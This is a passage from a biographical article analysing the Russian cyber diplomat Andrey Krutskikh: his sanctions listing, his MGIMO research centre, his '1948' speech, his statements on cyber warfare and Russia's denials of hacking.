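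Ukraine has put Krutskikh under sanctions. OpenSanctions shows him on the list of the country's National Security and Defense Council, under the sanctions law of August 2014. The Ukrainian president puts the council's decisions into force by decree, but the database doesn't give the date or number of the decree in his case. It repeats the legal basis several times and has several versions of his job title, so Ukraine may have listed him more than once. All the versions describe him as envoy or ambassador-at-large and none mentions the department. This might be because he was listed before 2020, or because officials copied an old title. OpenSanctions also collects American, British and EU sanctions, but Ukraine's is the only government list in his entry.

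In retirement, Krutskikh sits on the presidium of NAIIS. In his 2022 interview, he said that one of the association's main goals under its charter was to promote Russian initiatives and study difficult questions to help state bodies form their negotiating positions. Its president at the time was an adviser to the secretary of the Security Council. Krutskikh may therefore still have some influence on the positions that Lyukmanov and his colleagues defend, though his seat on the presidium does not prove it.

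## Academic work, public statements and how they were received

From 2017 Krutskikh also directed a centre at MGIMO University for research on international information security and science and technology policy. He kept this post when he took over the ministry's department in 2020, and ran both for more than two years.

### The MGIMO centre

The centre's main publication is a textbook, *International Information Security: Theory and Practice*, published in three volumes in 2019 and revised in 2021. Krutskikh called it the world's first comprehensive work on the subject in his 2022 interview. He edited it and the centre's staff wrote it, so it is unclear how much of the text is his. He also edited a 2021 report on Russia's approaches to the field with the MGIMO scholar Elena Zinovieva, and published a 2017 journal article on science and technology in world politics with a colleague, A. Biryukov.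 His official biography does not give titles or dates for the works it mentions.

The centre contributed directly to the diplomacy. It trained specialists, and its staff regularly spoke at events of the SCO, BRICS, ASEAN and other regional bodies. In March 2022 they joined an online meeting that the OEWG's chairman held for "interested non-state parties", and the OEWG's website later published the 2021 report. Their non-state status was questionable, because they worked at the Foreign Ministry's own university under a director who also headed the ministry department responsible for the talks.

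Krutskikh said the centre "defends the national interests of the Russian Federation" and gives expert support to foreign policy, and he did not claim that it was independent. He also openly called unofficial contacts between Russian and foreign experts a source of "ideological 'feeding'" for Russia's efforts abroad. Many governments pay for research and take advice from professors, but Krutskikh was unusual in being both professor and negotiator.

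The interview's reference list suggests how small this circle was. Seven of its 13 entries are Russian, and each of those includes the name of Krutskikh or someone he has published with. The centre's publications are therefore useful for learning what the Russian government wants, but readers will need other sources to judge whether its position is right.

### The Tallinn Manual and internet governance

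Krutskikh made a similar complaint about the Tallinn Manual. He conceded that it was an academic work with no legal force, but said its purpose was to promote the West's negotiating position. He also said staff of the NATO-accredited centre had prepared it, although the full title in his footnote credits invited experts.

The manual's contents explain some of the hostility. According to *Political Cyberwar on the Doorstep* (Chernenko, 2017), the first edition (2013) ran to 300 pages and was meant to prove that existing law was good enough for computer networks. Much of it restrains armies, which may not attack civilians or hospitals and should take special care to keep the reactor's cooling system intact if they disrupt a nuclear plant to cut the enemy's power. But it also explains when civilian facilities become lawful targets. A factory that makes software for the enemy's forces may be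 attacked even if it has other customers, and an attacker might hack a reservoir's controls to flood ground where the enemy plans to operate.

Krutskikh objected that the manual legitimises the military use of ICTs. His objection would be stronger if a complete ban were achievable, because the manual would then be conceding too much too early. Chernenko, a journalist at the Russian newspaper Kommersant, doubted that a ban was achievable and thought that no cyber power, including Russia, felt much need for binding limits. If armies are going to attack power stations through their computers anyway, it is better for them to have guidance that covers the cooling system.

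Krutskikh's criticism of internet governance focused on ICANN, whose non-state status he called a "screen" for American hegemony. His claim that the US government controlled ICANN was out of date by 2022. ICANN had managed internet names and numbers under a contract with the US Commerce Department, but the contract lapsed in October 2016. Two months before the interview, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, including .ru, and ICANN refused. A corporation under Washington's control might well have agreed. A stronger argument available to him was that ICANN remains subject to American law and courts.

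His alternative was the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, where only governments vote. He called it the "optimal institutional base" for governing the internet and accused the United States and its partners of openly sabotaging the ITU's involvement. In the same interview, he said he wanted business, NGOs and academics to take a more active part in the UN's security talks, but he wanted states to have a larger role in governing the internet and a sovereign right to regulate their own segments of it. That September, the American candidate for ITU secretary-general beat the Russian by 139 votes to 25. The result may partly reflect what members thought of Russian leadership, though they were choosing a person as well as a policy.

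Krutskikh has no known public statements on artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons.

### The "1948" speech

Krutskikh made his most disputed remarks in early 2016 at Infoforum, a Russian information security conference. SecurityCurve's *Castle Bravo Test*, a blog post from the following year, quotes them in English: "You think we are living in 2016. No, we are living in 1948." He explained that the Americans had not taken Moscow seriously until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, after which they talked to it as an equal. He said Russia was now "at the verge of having 'something' in the information arena" that would have the same effect.

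The post gives no source for the quotation and no Russian text. This makes the quotation hard to interpret, because much depends on the word "something" and on whether he said it menacingly or with a smile.

The historical account was doubtful in any case. The United States responded to the Soviet test by starting work on the hydrogen bomb, and the two sides did not sign their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles until 1972.

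The remarks looked more sinister after the US government formally accused Russia, in October 2016, of hacking American political organisations to interfere in the presidential election. Ignatius (2017) suggested in *Russia’s radical new strategy for information warfare*, a Washington Post column of 18 January, that the speech "may have been a precursor" of a doctrine on information operations that the Kremlin announced in December 2016. A senior American official told him that the Russians saw information as a domain of warfare, with many levels of conflict between peace and war. Ignatius also described the Russian view, in which America was pushing just as hard but denying it, and what Americans regarded as free speech looked like aggression.

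On the threatening reading, the "something" was a campaign of hacking and propaganda that Russia was about to begin. The timing fits. According to an American indictment of July 2018, Russian military intelligence started hacking the Clinton campaign in March 2016, within weeks of the speech. The reading also fits the argument of Connell and Vogler, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States, that Moscow sees the struggle over information as more or less constant and would therefore use offensive cyber operations fairly readily.

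The link to the doctrine is weaker. Meakins (2018), in *Living in (Digital) Denial*, a report for the European Leadership Network, found that the December document did not mention offensive operations and was almost entirely about defence. This does not clear Russia, since a government would hardly announce a secret campaign in a public doctrine, but it leaves Ignatius's theory based mostly on the dates. A Foreign Ministry envoy would also not normally hear about a military intelligence operation in advance, and one who had would be reckless to hint at it at a conference.

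A SecurityCurve article considered whether Krutskikh meant election meddling or the theft of hacking tools from America's National Security Agency. It concluded that neither quite fitted, because hiring trolls was hardly comparable to an atomic bomb and the stolen tools dated from 2013. The article leaned towards a weapon nobody had seen yet, but called this "wild-ass speculation". The best candidate since then is probably NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Washington did not treat Russia as an equal in response, but blamed its military and imposed sanctions.

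Krutskikh may instead have been talking about deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. He said the new capability would make the Americans talk, which a weapon can do without being used. Meakins does not discuss the speech but reads several of Krutskikh's other warnings as a policy of deterrence "in all but name". Meakins suggests that such threats tend to be vague because a specific one would reveal the software flaw it relied on.

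Another signal from Russia that year supports this reading. Meakins cites press reports, one dated 9 February 2016, that Russia would spend $200–250 million on offensive cyber capabilities. A spokesperson for the FSB, the Russian security service, said the announcement was meant to deter America. The Americans sent a similar message a few days before their election. NBC News, citing an anonymous official and classified documents, reported that US military hackers had penetrated Russia's power grid and the Kremlin's command systems and could attack them if necessary. Chernenko thought the leak was most likely deliberate.

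The wording of the speech fits deterrence better, but a government can advertise a capability and also use it. Krutskikh is not known to have responded to the column or explained what the "something" was.

### Warnings and offers

In his later statements, Krutskikh alternated between threats and invitations, sometimes within one interview. In spring 2018, amid talk that Britain might answer the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal with a cyberattack, he asked whether the English thought Russia would "just shrug it off". He also compared Europe to a small pug barking at the Russian "cyber-elephant", a reference to a well-known Russian fable.

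On 23 April 2019 he complained that American ministers were boasting about cyber operations against Russia, which he called "irresponsible foppery". According to TASS's *Diplomat cautions against attempts to launch cyberattacks against Russia*, he promised that anyone who came with a "cyber sword" would perish by the sword, a line Russians know from Sergei Eisenstein's 1938 film *Alexander Nevsky*. He ended by calling for diplomacy and "rules of the game".

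On 16 December 2021 he told a congress of political scientists at MGIMO that war in cyberspace "is underway and unfolding very intensively". He said the media were right to call it a third world war and the question now was who would lose, according to TASS's *Full-blown warfare in cyberspace in progress, says Russian diplomat*. He also described the UN talks as a way to "smooth over the possible consequences". That same month, the General Assembly adopted the resolution that Russia and the United States had co-sponsored.

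His figures for attacks on Russia are not much use. In April 2018 he spoke of more than 70 million against government resources, according to TASS's *Cybersecurity situation appalling, attacks number millions* (2018). At the MGIMO congress in December he said that Russia faced "thousands if not millions" every day, in the words of TASS's *Russia thwarts millions of cyberattacks every day, envoy says*. Five months later he said that Western countries had stepped up their attacks since the start of 2022, to as many as a million a week. Although he described an increase, that is about 143,000 a day, which would be a sharp fall if there had been millions a day in December. He may have been counting different things, since an automated attempt to guess a password and a successful break-in can each be recorded as an attack.

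His friendliest statement came in a Newsweek interview in March 2022, a month into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NAIIS (NAMIB in Russian) reposted the interview on its website and listed him as a member of its presidium, so he apparently held that seat while still in office. He said the main task was "not to frighten each other with digital means" and to reach agreements in time. He also said Russia was open to cooperation with every state, including the United States, "regardless of geopolitics", and compared the lack of binding law to a world without traffic rules. Newsweek reported the offer alongside Joe Biden's warning of possible Russian cyberattacks. The White House and State Department did not comment before publication.

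The article also says that Krutskikh once belonged to a Moscow delegation that negotiated with Washington on strategic offensive arms. It gives no date and names no treaty, but the claim is better evidence that he worked on nuclear arms control than anything in his official biography.

The offer did not last. In October TASS quoted him as saying that Washington could not win concessions from Russia by talking and that its policy of containing Russia in this field was "a hopeless case".

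Krutskikh constantly compared cyber weapons with nuclear weapons in these statements. He rejected Western officials' proposals for cyber deterrence, saying in April 2017 that nuclear weapons deter, whereas cyber weapons "are used every day and are used offensively". A month later a Russian newspaper published an interview with him under a headline likening cybersecurity to nuclear weapons, and in 2019 he warned of another Cuban Missile Crisis. He could consistently believe that cyber conflict may be as dangerous as nuclear war and that deterrence would not prevent it. His own threats of retaliation are harder to reconcile with his rejection of deterrence, because they rely on the same logic.

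### Proposing rules, denying attacks

The most damaging criticism of Krutskikh's public role is that his government is accused of breaking the rules he proposed. He told Newsweek that states should promise not to use information and communication technologies as a weapon, to interfere in domestic affairs or to disrupt critical infrastructure. Such a promise would have forbidden two operations that Western governments attribute to Russia: the theft of the Democratic Party's emails in 2016 and the release of the NotPetya malware in 2017.

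The Russian Foreign Ministry called the election charges baseless and said documentary evidence was "utterly absent". Krutskikh (2019) gave his fullest answer in an article for foreign newspapers that April. He relied on Russia's offer to publish the 2016 hotline correspondence and wrote that "Russia has nothing to fear – nor do we have anything to conceal." Washington had refused the offer, which he dated to early 2019 and a deputy foreign minister later dated to 2017.

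Krutskikh complained that several leading American outlets, which he did not name, had shown interest in the article and then turned it down, perhaps because they "got cold feet". It appeared in Sri Lanka instead, and The Jakarta Post (2019) printed a shorter version. Newsweek published a long interview with him three years later, which suggests that there was no general ban on him.

Publishing the correspondence would have shown what Moscow told Washington, but not whether it was true. Krutskikh's article does not mention that the US Justice Department had by then charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with the hacking, in an indictment that named their units and described their methods. His call for regular talks between the people who operated the hotlines was better supported, because three former American officials had also called for them. He wrote that the year before, the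 Americans had cancelled a meeting in Geneva two hours before it was due to start, when both delegations were already there.

He also had a more general defence, that nobody could reliably identify the source of a cyberattack. According to Meakins, he and many other Russian officials believed this. In 2016 he imagined a hacker from Islamic State who posed as the Russian government, attacked the United States and set off a war. Such deception is a real risk, as the software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korea. But investigators recognised that the clues were false, and the American charges of October 2020 also covered that attack.

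If attribution were impossible, no evidence could satisfy Moscow, so asking for it would be pointless. Krutskikh also did not hold his own side to this demand for evidence, since he blamed Western countries for the 2022 attacks on Russia without offering proof. But Western governments ask the public to take a lot on trust, because part of their evidence comes from intelligence sources they cannot reveal.

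Meakins thinks most of the Russian objections were sincere but also served to distract from Russia's own operations. The report also suggests that diplomats and academics who wanted international agreements had lost influence to hawks, particularly in the intelligence services. As a diplomat, Krutskikh would belong to the first group. If this is right, he may have meant what he proposed and had little say over what the hackers did. This explanation is charitable, and no direct evidence supports it in his case.

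Hypocrisy alone does not make a proposal bad. The Soviet Union had thousands of missiles when it negotiated limits on them, and the talks would have been pointless otherwise. But Soviet negotiators did not deny that the missiles existed, so both sides could discuss how many to give up. Krutskikh was offering to renounce operations that Russia said it had never carried out, while arguing that nobody could reliably tell who was behind an attack. Washington had little reason to think it would know if Russia broke its word.
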